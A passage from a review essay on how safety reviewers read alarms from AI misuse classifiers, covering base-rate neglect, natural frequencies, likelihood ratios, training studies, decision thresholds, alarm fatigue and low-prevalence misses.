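But the first classifier passed on those 54,900 requests because they looked suspicious, and a question about viruses that looks suspicious to one classifier will often look suspicious to another. In the extreme case, every harmless request that the second classifier would flag is among the 54,900. It then raises all 1,000 false alarms, and the PPV is 8%. The first stage saves a lot of computing in this case but doesn't prevent any false alarms.

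The PPV could therefore be between 8% and 62%, depending on how far the mistakes overlap. With the greatest possible overlap, the second classifier's false-positive rate on the requests it receives is 1.8%, or 18 times its rate on ordinary traffic. A display that combined error rates from separate tests of each stage would leave out this overlap and make the alarms look too reliable. Counts from the end of the real cascade already include it.

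People are unlikely to make the correction themselves. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) cites evidence that people treat two tests as independent unless told otherwise.

### Likelihood ratios

Schulz and colleagues studied a possible replacement for natural frequencies when there is more than one test. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For the invented classifier it is 900, so an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 900. This turns odds of 100 to 999,900 into about 90 to 1,000, which are the numbers of true and false alarms.

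With odds, a reviewer can account for a second piece of evidence with one more multiplication. Suppose the reviewer checks the account's history and finds a warning sign that appears in 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds rise from 90 to 1,000 to 810 to 1,000, and the probability of harm is about 45%. With counts, the reviewer would have to calculate 90% of 90 and 10% of 1,000 to get 81 and 100, then divide 81 by 181.

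Schulz and colleagues tested both formats on 167 medical students in Berlin and 162 psychology students in Konstanz. Every student used both, in random order, to interpret a test for a virus. The natural frequencies were the same as in the mammogram problem. In the other format, the odds of infection were 10 to 990 and a positive result raised them eightfold.

| Question | Correct with natural frequencies | Correct with odds and likelihood ratios |
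|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

With two tests, students did better using likelihood ratios than natural frequencies, but nearly nine in ten of those using likelihood ratios still got the answer wrong. With natural frequencies, the most common mistake was to repeat the PPV of the first test. Of the 119 students who had solved the single-test problem with natural frequencies, only 12 solved the two-test version, compared with 29 of 71 for likelihood ratios.

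The natural-frequency version was hard partly because it gave no counts for the second test. Students had to turn 8 out of 10 back into 80%, and 95 out of 990 into 9.6%, before applying those rates to the people who had tested positive once. A display could do these calculations for them. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment in which natural frequencies raised medical students' scores by about 30 percentage points, whether the problem had two pieces of evidence or three. Schulz and colleagues explain that earlier studies like this one supplied the counts for each combination of results, so people only had to choose the right counts.

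For a fixed cascade, a company can count the final outputs and show staff those numbers. Likelihood ratios are more useful when a reviewer must add evidence that nobody has counted in advance, such as a detail of one account.

But students found likelihood ratios harder to understand than natural frequencies, giving them median ease ratings of −15 and 19 respectively on a scale from −50 to 50. They also judged the same test to be more accurate when it was described with likelihood ratios, and the ratio there was only 8. "An alarm makes harm 900 times more likely" could sound close to proof, and a reviewer who saw it without the starting odds might neglect the base rate even more than before. The trial can't show whether this would happen when harmful requests are very rare, because its base rate was 1%.

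A logarithmic scale might help here by keeping the starting odds visible. On a vertical line with even odds at the top and 100 pixels for each factor of ten, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 starts 400 pixels below the top. An alarm moves the marker up 295 pixels, to about 1 to 11. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the marker starts 600 pixels below the top and an alarm moves it up by the same 295 pixels. This display can show very rare events without making them too small to see, but it isn't area-proportional and would need testing before anyone relied on it.

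Schulz and colleagues argue that a likelihood ratio has the advantage of not depending on the base rate, so the same number should work for different populations. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had already objected to a similar argument in 1999. Mammograms miss more cancers in younger women, who also have fewer cancers, so the base rate and the sensitivity change together. People also decide what counts as a positive result partly based on how common the condition is. A company that adjusts its classifier's threshold for a new product would change the likelihood ratio too.

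Multiplying likelihood ratios also requires the classifiers' mistakes to be independent. In the cascade, the first stage passes on 100% of harmful requests and about 5.5% of harmless ones, a ratio of about 18. Multiplying that by the second classifier's ratio of 900 gives a PPV of 62%, but if the two classifiers make exactly the same mistakes, the true PPV is 8%.

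## Do trained professionals benefit, and does the benefit last?

Most of the experiments so far tested students or crowdworkers. Safety staff might do much better, because they interpret alarms for a living and some have scientific or technical training. But when researchers gave similar problems to physicians, trainee intelligence analysts and people learning to build classifiers, many of them made the usual mistakes when the numbers were percentages.

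### Physicians

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer also asked 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf for the PPVs of four diagnostic tests (*Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, 1998). The physicians were right 10% of the time with probabilities and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. The Salzburg students had scored 16% and 46%. The problems weren't identical, but there is no sign that the physicians' experience with test results helped them reason better from probabilities.

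Gigerenzer later gave 160 gynaecologists a version of the mammogram problem at the start of a training session. The base rate was 1%, the sensitivity 90% and the false-positive rate 9%, which makes the PPV about 9%. Sixty per cent of the gynaecologists thought it was between 80% and 90%. Another 19% gave the base rate, 1%, as if a positive result did not change the probability of cancer.

According to Gigerenzer's article for the Association for Psychological Science, which puts the group at 150, 21% of the gynaecologists answered correctly before a one-hour lecture on natural frequencies and 87% did afterwards. Part of that rise may come from seeing the same kind of problem twice. The second test also came straight after the lecture, so it can't show what they remembered a month later.

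### Wrong, and how confident?

Hefter and colleagues wanted to know whether doctors who get these problems wrong realise that they are guessing. They gave eight problems to 30 physicians from two German hospitals and 56 psychology and medical students. All eight used percentages, so the study can't show whether natural frequencies would have helped.

After each problem, people rated their certainty from 0 to 4. They gained that many points for a correct answer and lost that many for a wrong one, so a wrong answer given with full certainty scored −4 and a pure guess scored 0.

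| Group | People | Wrong answers, averaged over the eight problems | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56 | 83% | −0.83 |
| All physicians | 30 | 77% | −0.55 |
| Resident physicians | 11 | 87% | −1.24 |
| Specialists and senior physicians | 19 | 71% | −0.15 |

The physicians didn't score significantly higher than the psychology students. The study included only 30 physicians, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage, and the students had probably studied more statistics than most people.

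The senior group scored significantly higher than the residents, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.01 standard deviations, which is negligible, to 1.55, which is very large. If the difference is real, senior doctors may have learned from experience how often positive results are false. Hefter and colleagues also suggest that people with stronger analytical skills may be more likely to reach senior posts, but the two groups had the same average score on a short test of cognitive reflection, which counts slightly against that explanation.

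Reviewers might learn less from experience than doctors do, because a doctor often finds out later whether a patient had the disease, while a reviewer may never find out what a user intended.

Of the 30 physicians, 21 had negative scores, including all 11 residents. Hefter and colleagues interpret this as a sign of misconceptions, meaning false beliefs held with confidence. They caution that a negative average doesn't mean most wrong answers were confident ones.

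The published figures allow a rough estimate of how confident people were in their wrong answers. About 81% of all answers were wrong, and the average score was −0.73. Average confidence in the wrong answers must therefore have been about 0.9 out of 4 if people had no confidence in their correct answers, and about 1.9 if they were completely certain of them. So on average, people were somewhat confident in their mistakes, but below the midpoint of the scale.

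That is mildly good news for display designers, because a reviewer with doubts is more likely to look at the display. For people without doubts, Hefter and colleagues propose testing "refutation texts", which state a common mistake, explain why it is wrong and then work through an example. A refutation text for reviewers could begin with the mistaken belief that if a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests, about 90% of its alarms must be correct.

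### Intelligence analysts and lawyers

Intelligence analysts are probably the closest professional parallel to safety staff, because they also judge from incomplete evidence whether someone is a threat. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school before and after a tutorial. An earlier presentation from Defence R&D Canada describes the training as a 20-minute session.

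The trainees imagined a game show with eight mystery people, each from one of two equal-sized groups, A and B. In one problem, 42% of Group A and 2% of Group B had some attribute, such as being a smoker, and the mystery person had it too. The chance that this person belonged to Group A was therefore 95%, and the chance for Group B was 5%. Someone who commits the inverse fallacy would answer 42% and 2%, which add up to only 44%.

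In the tutorial, the trainees learned to draw a tree of natural frequencies, find everyone who fits the evidence and then find the people of interest among them. Most trainees worked with examples about detecting insurgents. Afterwards, the share whose two answers always added up to 100% rose from 54% to 83%, excluding three people who had mostly answered 50% and 50% before the tutorial. The share who always picked the group they had rated as more likely rose from 53% to 83%.

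The tutorial included the rule that the two answers should add up to 100%, so some participants may have learned only that. But participants' answers also moved closer to those from Bayes' theorem, which the rule alone wouldn't guarantee. The study had no control group, and the second test came immediately after the tutorial.

The larger problem for misuse alarms is that the two groups were equally common, so a trainee could ignore the base rate and still get every question right. Mandel's results suggest that analysts can learn to avoid the inverse fallacy, but they can't show whether analysts would remember that harmful requests are rare.

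Trainees on the senior course did no better than those on the junior course, unlike the senior physicians in the German study. This fits a more general warning in *Individual Reasoning*, Spellman's (2011) chapter on intelligence analysis. Spellman accepts that frequencies reduce some reasoning errors, but says most errors affect experts as well as novices and are hard to train away.

Mandel also points out that analysts seldom have numbers for the uncertainty in their evidence, which limits how much they can use Bayes' theorem. A reviewer is slightly better off, because a company at least knows its flag rate.

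There is less evidence on lawyers. Böcherer-Linder, Eichler and Vogel reported in *Visualizing Statistical Information with Unit Squares* (2018) that nobody had yet run a training study with lawyers. Fenwick and colleagues describe a later trial by Steib and others, but its 515 participants were law and medical students. The trial compared four computer courses with no course. The courses used double trees with natural frequencies, unit squares with natural frequencies, natural frequencies alone, or trees with probabilities. All four helped. The double tree worked for students of every ability, but the unit square was demanding to learn.

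### People who learn to build classifiers

Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, asked people on introductory machine-learning courses about a classifier that detects lions in photos. It never misses a lion, but it wrongly flags 5% of photos without one. One photo in 1,000 contains a lion, so the PPV is about 2%.

Of the first 98 people, 39% chose the right answer from a list of seven options. Another 32% chose the answer 95%, which ignores the base rate.

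A second set of 153 people answered the lion question and a similar one about diseased tomato bushes, with counts in place of percentages.

| Group | Lions, first set of people | Lions, second set | Tomatoes, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, electrical engineering and data science undergraduates | 39% | 62% | 69% |
| Social science and digital humanities researchers | 62% | 51% | 65% |
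| High-school computer science teachers | 19% | 26% | 24% |
| Everyone | 39% | 50% | 58% |

Counts seem to have helped only a little here, but they weren't natural frequencies. In the tomato question, the algorithm flags 5 out of every 100 healthy bushes, and about 1 bush in 1,000 is diseased. Those are normalised frequencies, with a separate total for each group. Mike and Hazzan didn't test a natural-frequency version, in which 1 of 1,000 bushes would be diseased and flagged, and the algorithm would also flag about 50 of the 999 healthy ones.

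The undergraduates did much better on the lion question, which used percentages, when they also had the tomato question, which used counts. Mike and Hazzan think the counts helped them see how to solve the percentage version. That's plausible, but the two groups were made up of different undergraduates, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the groups.

A technical background was a poor predictor of success. The teachers, who worked with computers every day, did worst, while the researchers from the social sciences and humanities did about as well as the engineering students. A company therefore shouldn't assume an engineer on its safety team will read an alarm correctly.

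Engineers may misjudge a classifier's PPV because they often calculate it from a test set that contains far more positive examples than real traffic does. Mike and Hazzan give an example of a classifier tested on 500 cats and 500 dogs. It labels 505 photos as cats and is right about 480 of them, or 95%. If only one photo in 1,000 showed a cat, the same error rates would give a PPV of about 2%. An engineer who relied on the 95% figure would greatly overestimate the PPV on real photos, even though the figure was correct for the test set.

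### A display or a skill?

A natural-frequency display might help reviewers by turning percentages into counts for them whenever it is on the screen. Or reviewers might learn to do the conversion themselves, and still be able to do it without the display. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* makes a similar distinction for medical students, where "agency" comes from an hour of training in drawing frequency trees.

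Most of the evidence in the earlier sections is about how displays help people while they can see them. Fenwick and colleagues describe another example, in which Kunzelmann and others gave advanced medical students diagrams with all the numbers filled in. With double trees, the students solved 80% of the problems in natural frequencies and 73% of those in probabilities. A good diagram had nearly closed the gap between the formats, but nobody then tested the students without it.

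To test for a skill, researchers have to give people new problems in percentages, without help. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer did this in 2001 with a one-to-two-hour computer tutorial. It taught some people to represent percentages as counts in a tree or a grid, and others to use Bayes' theorem. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* gives results from one of their experiments, and Fenwick and colleagues summarise two later studies.

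| Researchers | What people learned | Correct soon after | Correct later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer | Counts in trees or grids | 90% | 90% after five weeks |
| Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer | Bayes' theorem | about 65% | about 20% after five weeks |
| Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage | Counts in trees | not reported | 47% after two months |
| Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage | Bayes' theorem | not reported | 16% after two months |
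| Sirota and others | Counts or chances, with diagrams | 64% to 74% | about 55% after one week |

In another of Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's experiments, people who had learned with counts did just as well three months later. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* cites this as proof that people can learn Bayesian reasoning and retain it. The other two studies suggest that 90% is at the high end. In Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage's study, medical students had a one-hour class, and two months later more than half of them couldn't solve the problem. Still, almost none of them could before the class, and students who had learned the formula instead did much worse.

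Counting may be easier to remember than Bayes' theorem because there is less to memorize. You pick a population, split it and count the positives, and you can often spot a mistake because the groups don't add up. Bayes' theorem has no such check if you forget which term goes where.

Teaching the formula sometimes works as well as teaching natural frequencies. Fenwick and colleagues' *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* reports a trial in South Korea that randomly assigned medical students to watch a 15-minute video about one method or the other. About 86% of answers were correct afterwards with either method. Students new to the subject gained more from the tree, but those who already knew the formula often did as well or better with the formula.

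People can also learn to draw area displays themselves. Böcherer-Linder and colleagues spent 20 minutes teaching 15 mathematics education students to turn percentages into a rough unit square with counts written in it. Correct answers rose from 8 to 32 out of 45. The students didn't draw the squares to scale, so any benefit would come from the layout and the counts rather than the areas.

One of the three test problems was about a spam filter, and the number of students who solved it rose from 2 to 9. But 10% of the emails were spam, and the correct PPV was 83%, close to the filter's sensitivity of 85%, so a student who still made the inverse fallacy and answered 85% would have been almost right.

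Training examples often start with 1,000 people, which is enough for common diseases but not for rare misuse. Training for safety staff should therefore cover how to choose a large enough population.

### Practice without teaching

Some of these gains might come simply from doing the problems more than once. Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026), in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, tested this with 256 people recruited online in Britain. Everyone solved four problems in natural frequencies, practised on six more the next day and then did the original four again. They repeated those four 8 to 10 days later.

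During practice, one group read plain text and got no feedback. A second group saw the important numbers and words highlighted, and learned after each answer whether it was right. The third got the same feedback plus a 32-second animation that sorted icons into groups. These are the results for the people who had to find the PPV:

| Practice | Before | Right after | 8 to 10 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
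| Plain text | 35% | 60% | 59% |
| Highlighting and feedback | 39% | 66% | 64% |
| Animation and feedback | 49% | 71% | 66% |

The plain-text group improved by 25 percentage points and kept nearly all of that gain. Neither the highlighting nor the animation was consistently better than plain text, including among people who got all four problems wrong at the start.

If repetition can add 25 points, studies without a control group are harder to interpret, because some of the improvement among the gynaecologists, the intelligence analysts and the students who drew unit squares could have come from repetition. Böcherer-Linder and colleagues had argued that control groups in similar studies hardly improved. That could be true even if repetition added 25 points elsewhere, because their test used percentages, and repeating a hard problem may not help people who never work out how to start. Repetition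 is unlikely to explain all of the gynaecologists' rise from 21% to 87%.

Pighin and colleagues used the same four problems each time, so people may have remembered how they worked. Every problem also used natural frequencies, so the study shows that people get better at using counts but doesn't test whether they learn to convert percentages into counts.

Reviewers won't necessarily pick up the skill just by handling alarms. The people in this experiment practised on problems that contained every number they needed, whereas a reviewer may read a thousand alarms without ever seeing the base rate or working out a PPV.

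### Would safety staff gain more or less?

Safety staff may be more numerate than the people in most of these experiments, and anyone who can already solve the problem in percentages has little to gain from counts. But among the machine-learning undergraduates who answered both questions, 38% got the lion question wrong and so had room to improve.

On the other hand, natural frequencies helped the more numerate group in McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis by more percentage points than the less numerate group. Steib and others found the same with training, which helped most among students who had been good at mathematics at school. They call this the Matthew effect.

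These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people can be good with numbers without knowing how to solve this problem. Reviewers who are comfortable with numbers but have never learned a method for solving it will probably gain the most. The physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf may have been like that, since they went from 10% to 46% without training. A biologist hired to judge questions about viruses could be in a similar position. A statistician may gain little accuracy but still save time, since *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* found that medical students solved problems faster with natural frequencies and trees.

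The average gain for a safety team would therefore depend on who is in it, and none of these studies gives a figure that a company could use for its own team. For everyday review, a company can keep the counts on the screen, so it matters less if staff forget how to calculate them. Staff would need to do the calculation themselves when a report gives a classifier's error rates only as percentages, or when traffic changes before anyone has updated the display.

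## Do better estimates lead to better decisions about alarms?

A reviewer who correctly believes that 8% of alarms are real still has to decide what to do about the next one. Most experiments so far asked people for one number about an anonymous case, and little depended on the answer. Reviewers instead read the flagged exchange and make many decisions in a row, and missing a real case may do far more harm than looking into a harmless one. A display could therefore improve reviewers' estimates without improving their decisions, and could even make those decisions worse.

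### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Suppose a reviewer can either suspend an account or do nothing. Let *b* be the benefit of suspending it when the alarm is real, and *w* the cost of suspending it when the alarm is false, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting on an alarm brings a benefit of PPV × *b* and a cost of (1 − PPV) × *w*. Acting is worthwhile when the benefit is larger than the cost, which happens when

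$$\text{PPV} > \frac{w}{w+b}$$

If *b* is 20 times *w*, this threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The invented classifier's PPV is 8%, so the reviewer should act. If *b* is only 5 times *w*, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, and the reviewer shouldn't act without further evidence.

A hypothetical reviewer believes that 99.9% of alarms are real until a display corrects the estimate to 8%. The table gives the total result over 1,090 alarms, counting each wrongful suspension as a loss of 1.

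| What the reviewer does | *b* is 5 times *w* | *b* is 20 times *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Believes 99.9% and suspends every account | −550 | +800 |
| Believes 8% and applies the threshold | 0 | +800 |
| Believes 8% and ignores alarms that are probably false | 0 | 0 |

When *b* is 5 times *w*, the display prevents a loss of 550. When *b* is 20 times *w*, the display makes no difference to a reviewer who applies the threshold. But a reviewer who ignores the alarms because most are false gives up a gain of 800, and would have done better with the wrong estimate. Ignoring every alarm that is probably false means using a threshold of 50%, which is correct only if *b* and *w* are equal.

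The threshold also depends on the action. To use invented figures again, reading an exchange for five minutes might be worthwhile at a PPV of 0.1%, while reporting somebody to the authorities might require 50% or more. An alarm with a PPV of 8% would then justify reading the exchange but not reporting the user.

In practice, nobody knows *b* very well. Preventing a biological attack would be enormously valuable, but few harmful requests would lead to one, and a suspended user might switch to another company's model. If a company counts the full harm of an attack as the benefit of every correct suspension, the threshold falls so low that almost any alarm justifies almost any action.

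Reviewers can also read the exchange before they decide. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, they should act when the likelihood ratio of what they read is greater than

$$\frac{w}{b} \times \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}}$$

For the invented classifier, the second fraction is 1,000/90, or about 11. If *b* is 5 times *w*, the text has to be at least 2.2 times as typical of true alarms as of false ones. If *b* is 20 times *w*, a ratio of 0.56 is enough, so the reviewer should act even on text that looks slightly more like a false alarm. A reviewer could therefore be right to act on many alarms, or on few, when the PPV is 8%. But a vivid exchange could make the reviewer forget the 8% altogether, just as worthless personality sketches led people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment to ignore the base rates.

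### Crying wolf

People who get too many false alarms may stop responding to true ones, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. In 2000, Axelsson considered a small network where 100 false alarms a day alongside two real ones would give a PPV of about 2%. Axelsson expected the security officer to stop caring, even with enough time to check all 102. Security experts had long advised would-be intruders to strike during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

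Axelsson extrapolated from research on places like power stations and paper mills, because nobody had yet done such experiments on intrusion detection. Ignoring the 102 alarms could also be the right choice, by the formula above, if the benefit of catching an intruder is less than 50 times the loss from a wasted check.

In later experiments reviewed in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, operators who learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to roughly that share of alarms. They also checked alarms more often when they knew the system was unreliable. This suggests that people use a PPV when they have one, which is encouraging for displays.

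But responding to 8% of alarms because 8% are real is a poor strategy. If reviewers picked those alarms at random, they would act on about 90 of the 1,090 and catch only 7 of the 90 real cases. With *b* at 20 times *w*, they would gain about 66, compared with 800 if they acted on every alarm. When reviewers can't tell alarms apart, the best policy is to act on all of them or none of them, depending on the threshold. People who can't check an alarm do tend to respond to nearly all or nearly none, though they don't necessarily choose the better option.

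The same paper describes an experiment with 51 people, recruited largely through computing courses and mailing lists at a university in North Carolina. They played junior security analysts and sorted 50 alarms about users who had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. They could escalate each alarm to a senior analyst or dismiss it. Nobody told them how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

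| | 25 true and 25 false alarms | 7 true and 43 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Average time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

There was no clear cry-wolf effect. People in the second group escalated a smaller share of true alarms on average (69%, compared with 78%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only seven true alarms per person, the experiment could have missed a real decline.

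Most of the drop from 80% to 33% follows from the base rate. Someone who escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would be right about 80% of escalations in the first group and 39% in the second, with the same skill. One participant in the second group reported escalating doubtful cases "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". That may be sensible if missing a threat is worse than escalating a false alarm, although somebody then has to investigate those cases.

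A session of less than an hour can't show how months of false alarms affect people. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, where staff monitor an organisation's computers for attacks. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. The researchers also interviewed 21 such staff, who attributed most false positives to "benign triggers". In these cases the tool correctly detects what it was set up to detect, such as an outdated version of Java, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it.

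A vaccine researcher's harmless question about a dangerous virus could set off a misuse classifier. Reviewers who count such alarms as errors may lose trust in a classifier that is working as intended. This is partly the dispute over what counts as a true alarm, but it also affects whether reviewers take the next alarm seriously.

Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target. A newly installed tool detected malware designed to steal customers' credit card data. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The Minneapolis team may have distrusted the alarm because of earlier false ones, but a single case can't establish that.

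*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. A misuse team could, for example, watch an account for further alarms before suspending it. This would work better against a user who needs help with many steps than against one who needs a single answer.

### Missing what is rare

Reviewers can also pay close attention to every alarm and still miss the real ones. Psychologists have studied this with tasks such as finding weapons in X-rays of luggage or tumours in mammograms. When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more when the researchers changed only how common the targets were.

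The main cause seems to be that people demand more evidence before they say a target is there. They remain about as good at telling targets from other things, so they also raise fewer false alarms. Radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports a similar problem among security professionals, who missed fake IDs when fakes were rare.

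At the reviewer's stage of the cascade, 8% of requests are harmful. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the lowest rate in the experiment and the closest to the reviewer's 8%, the students missed 51.1% of them on average.

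Asking more people didn't help. Epping and colleagues took seven students' answers for each image and went with the majority, which missed even more of the cancerous cells. The reason is simple arithmetic. If each of three people independently has a probability *p* of recognising a cancerous cell, the majority recognises it with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

When each person catches fewer than half of the real cases, a majority vote of three catches fewer than one person would. If each person independently catches 40% of the cancerous cells, a majority of three catches 35%. A company that has three reviewers vote on each alarm could therefore miss more real cases than if it used one.

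The researchers had told these students how many of the cells were cancerous, and the students seem to have taken this base rate into account. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and 10% of the cells are cancerous, a person should call a cell cancerous only if its appearance is at least nine times as typical of cancerous cells as of healthy ones. Someone who follows this rule will miss many cancerous cells but make fewer mistakes overall. The rule is bad only if a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, as it usually is.

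So a natural-frequency display could make reviewers miss more real cases by improving their estimates. Nobody has tested this with misuse alarms, and the evidence from other tasks is indirect. But much of that evidence concerns feedback, which matters partly because it shows people how rare the targets are.

*How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online study in which volunteers judged images of skin lesions. When targets were rare, volunteers who got feedback became more reluctant to report one, and this reluctance carried over to the next set of images. Volunteers who got no feedback didn't show this reluctance. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even start to count milder examples as targets when clear ones become rare. A reviewer without feedback might similarly begin to see harm in ordinary biology questions, although Caruso and colleagues note that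 this shift doesn't reliably appear in visual search.

Several researchers have reduced misses by making targets seem more common. One method is to mix in short bursts of cases with many targets and give feedback only on those. Epping and colleagues tried something similar in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. The platform also mixed in cells with known answers for feedback and scoring. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the cells with known answers were cancerous than when 20% were.

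That method works against an accurate display, because the feedback trains reviewers to act as if real cases were common when the display shows that they are rare. It can also make people too ready to report a case, as exaggerated feedback about missed cancers did in a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe.

Epping and colleagues also reduced misses by asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no. This fits the threshold formula better, because a reviewer can give an estimate of 15% and the company can decide whether that is enough to act on. They then used the cells with known answers to correct estimates that were systematically too low. Image classifiers trained on the corrected labels detected cancerous cells more reliably. Correcting labels could also matter for misuse if a company trains its next classifier on reviewers' decisions, since a real case that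 a reviewer dismisses would train the classifier to let similar requests through.

### Learning from experience

Word problems may underestimate what people can do with base rates. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, describe two lines of research with opposite conclusions. People update their beliefs roughly as Bayes' theorem requires when they see cases one after another, often with feedback, but they often fail to do so when they read a summary of the same statistics.

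In *Experienced Probabilities Increase Understanding of Diagnostic Test Results in Younger and Older Adults* (2017), 80 younger and 80 older adults learned about medical tests for two fictitious diseases, either from a written passage containing the statistics or from a slideshow of representative cases. Both age groups estimated the PPV more accurately after the slideshow. Those who read the passage overestimated it.

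Word problems are hard partly because of how they are worded. In seven experiments with 4,909 adults, Sirota and colleagues found that natural frequencies worked better than probabilities only when the researchers also improved the wording. They made it clearer which group each number belonged to, and introduced the false positives with a phrase like "In addition to those 12 women".

A slideshow of all traffic wouldn't be practical for a misuse classifier. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and one slide per second, viewers would wait almost three hours, on average, for the first harmful request. A slideshow of alarms would be much shorter, because about one in twelve alarms is real. Reviewers already see a similar series of alarms at work, but nobody tells them which ones are real.

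Even with complete feedback, people learn slowly if they start with a wrong idea. In *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024), students estimated how likely a project was to succeed after a positive test result. Of 100 projects, 15 were successes, and the test was right 80% of the time, so the correct answer was 41%. They repeated the task for 200 rounds and saw the true outcome after each one.

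| What the students had | Average estimate after 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Base rate, test accuracy and feedback | 54% |
| Feedback only | 46% |
| Base rate, test accuracy, feedback and a message that their first answer was wrong | 43% |
| Base rate, test accuracy, feedback and a running summary | 44% |
| Feedback and a running summary, without the base rate or test accuracy | 41% |

Students who knew the base rate and the accuracy of the test ended up further from the right answer than students who knew neither. More than half of those with the numbers began by ignoring the base rate completely, and many were confident enough to pay little attention to the feedback. When Esponda and colleagues let people lock in their answer and stop looking at results, half of those with the numbers wanted to see no more than 20 rounds, compared with 6% of those without them.

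This doesn't mean a company should hide the base rate from reviewers. The students had to combine the figures themselves, whereas a good display does most of the calculation. The running summary is closer to such a display because it counted past results and showed how often a positive test had been followed by success. It brought the average to within three percentage points of the correct answer, even for students who had the misleading start.

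The students without the numbers had learned what to expect from one test, but not how to work it out. When Esponda and colleagues changed the base rate and the accuracy and gave everybody the new figures, these students did worse than those who had seen figures from the start. In a related experiment, *Mental Models and Transfer Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2023) tested whether people raised their estimates after a positive signal and lowered them after a negative one. Only half of the people who had learned to do this still did it when the numbers changed, and the numbers change whenever engineers retrain a classifier.

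Reviewers also lack the feedback that made this learning possible. Over 200 rounds, a student saw about 59 positive tests and found out which 24 or so were followed by success. A reviewer may not find out for months, or ever, whether an alarm was real. *When experience does not promote expertise* notes that people who check IDs lack feedback for the same reason, since a screener would not be needed if anyone already knew the right answer.

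Reviewers' own experience can also mislead them when real cases are rare. If the PPV is 0.2%, a reviewer who handles 500 alarms has about a 37% chance of never seeing a real one. A reviewer who sees none could reasonably conclude that the alarms are always false, even with perfect feedback. Pooled counts from the team would give a better estimate than any one person's memory.

Experience can also affect judgment in ways unrelated to base rates. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* studied people who decide what may stay on online platforms, probably one of the closest jobs to reviewing misuse alarms. The moderators rated news headlines as more accurate if they had seen them before, whether or not the headlines were true. This suggests that professional experience judging content offers limited protection against ordinary biases, though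 it isn't evidence about alarms.

### When the AI is biased too

An alarm is a kind of advice that the reviewer can accept or reject. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) studied how people use such advice when the AI overpredicts something rare. In the study, 46 people in Britain decided whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer. They did this 60 times with an AI trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and 60 times with one trained mostly on dengue cases.

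People largely stopped following advice from the AI that overdiagnosed dengue. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its advice 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the balanced AI. This resembles the cry-wolf effect, since they rejected good advice along with bad.

At the same time, seeing the biased AI's advice raised the odds that people would choose dengue over a cold by more than half, while seeing the balanced AI's advice reduced them by about a fifth. People also became more likely to choose dengue as the trials went on, even before they saw the AI's advice. von Felten and colleagues conclude that the AI's bias and people's base-rate neglect reinforced each other.

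That conclusion is tentative. At the start, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they hadn't neglected the difference between those two base rates. The researchers described the base rates only in words, such as "very rare" for dengue. These descriptions didn't match the cases participants saw, because the researchers had generated equal numbers of synthetic patients for each disease. They also chose the cases so that half of the advice from each AI was wrong, which kept the comparison fair but made both systems look much worse than they were.

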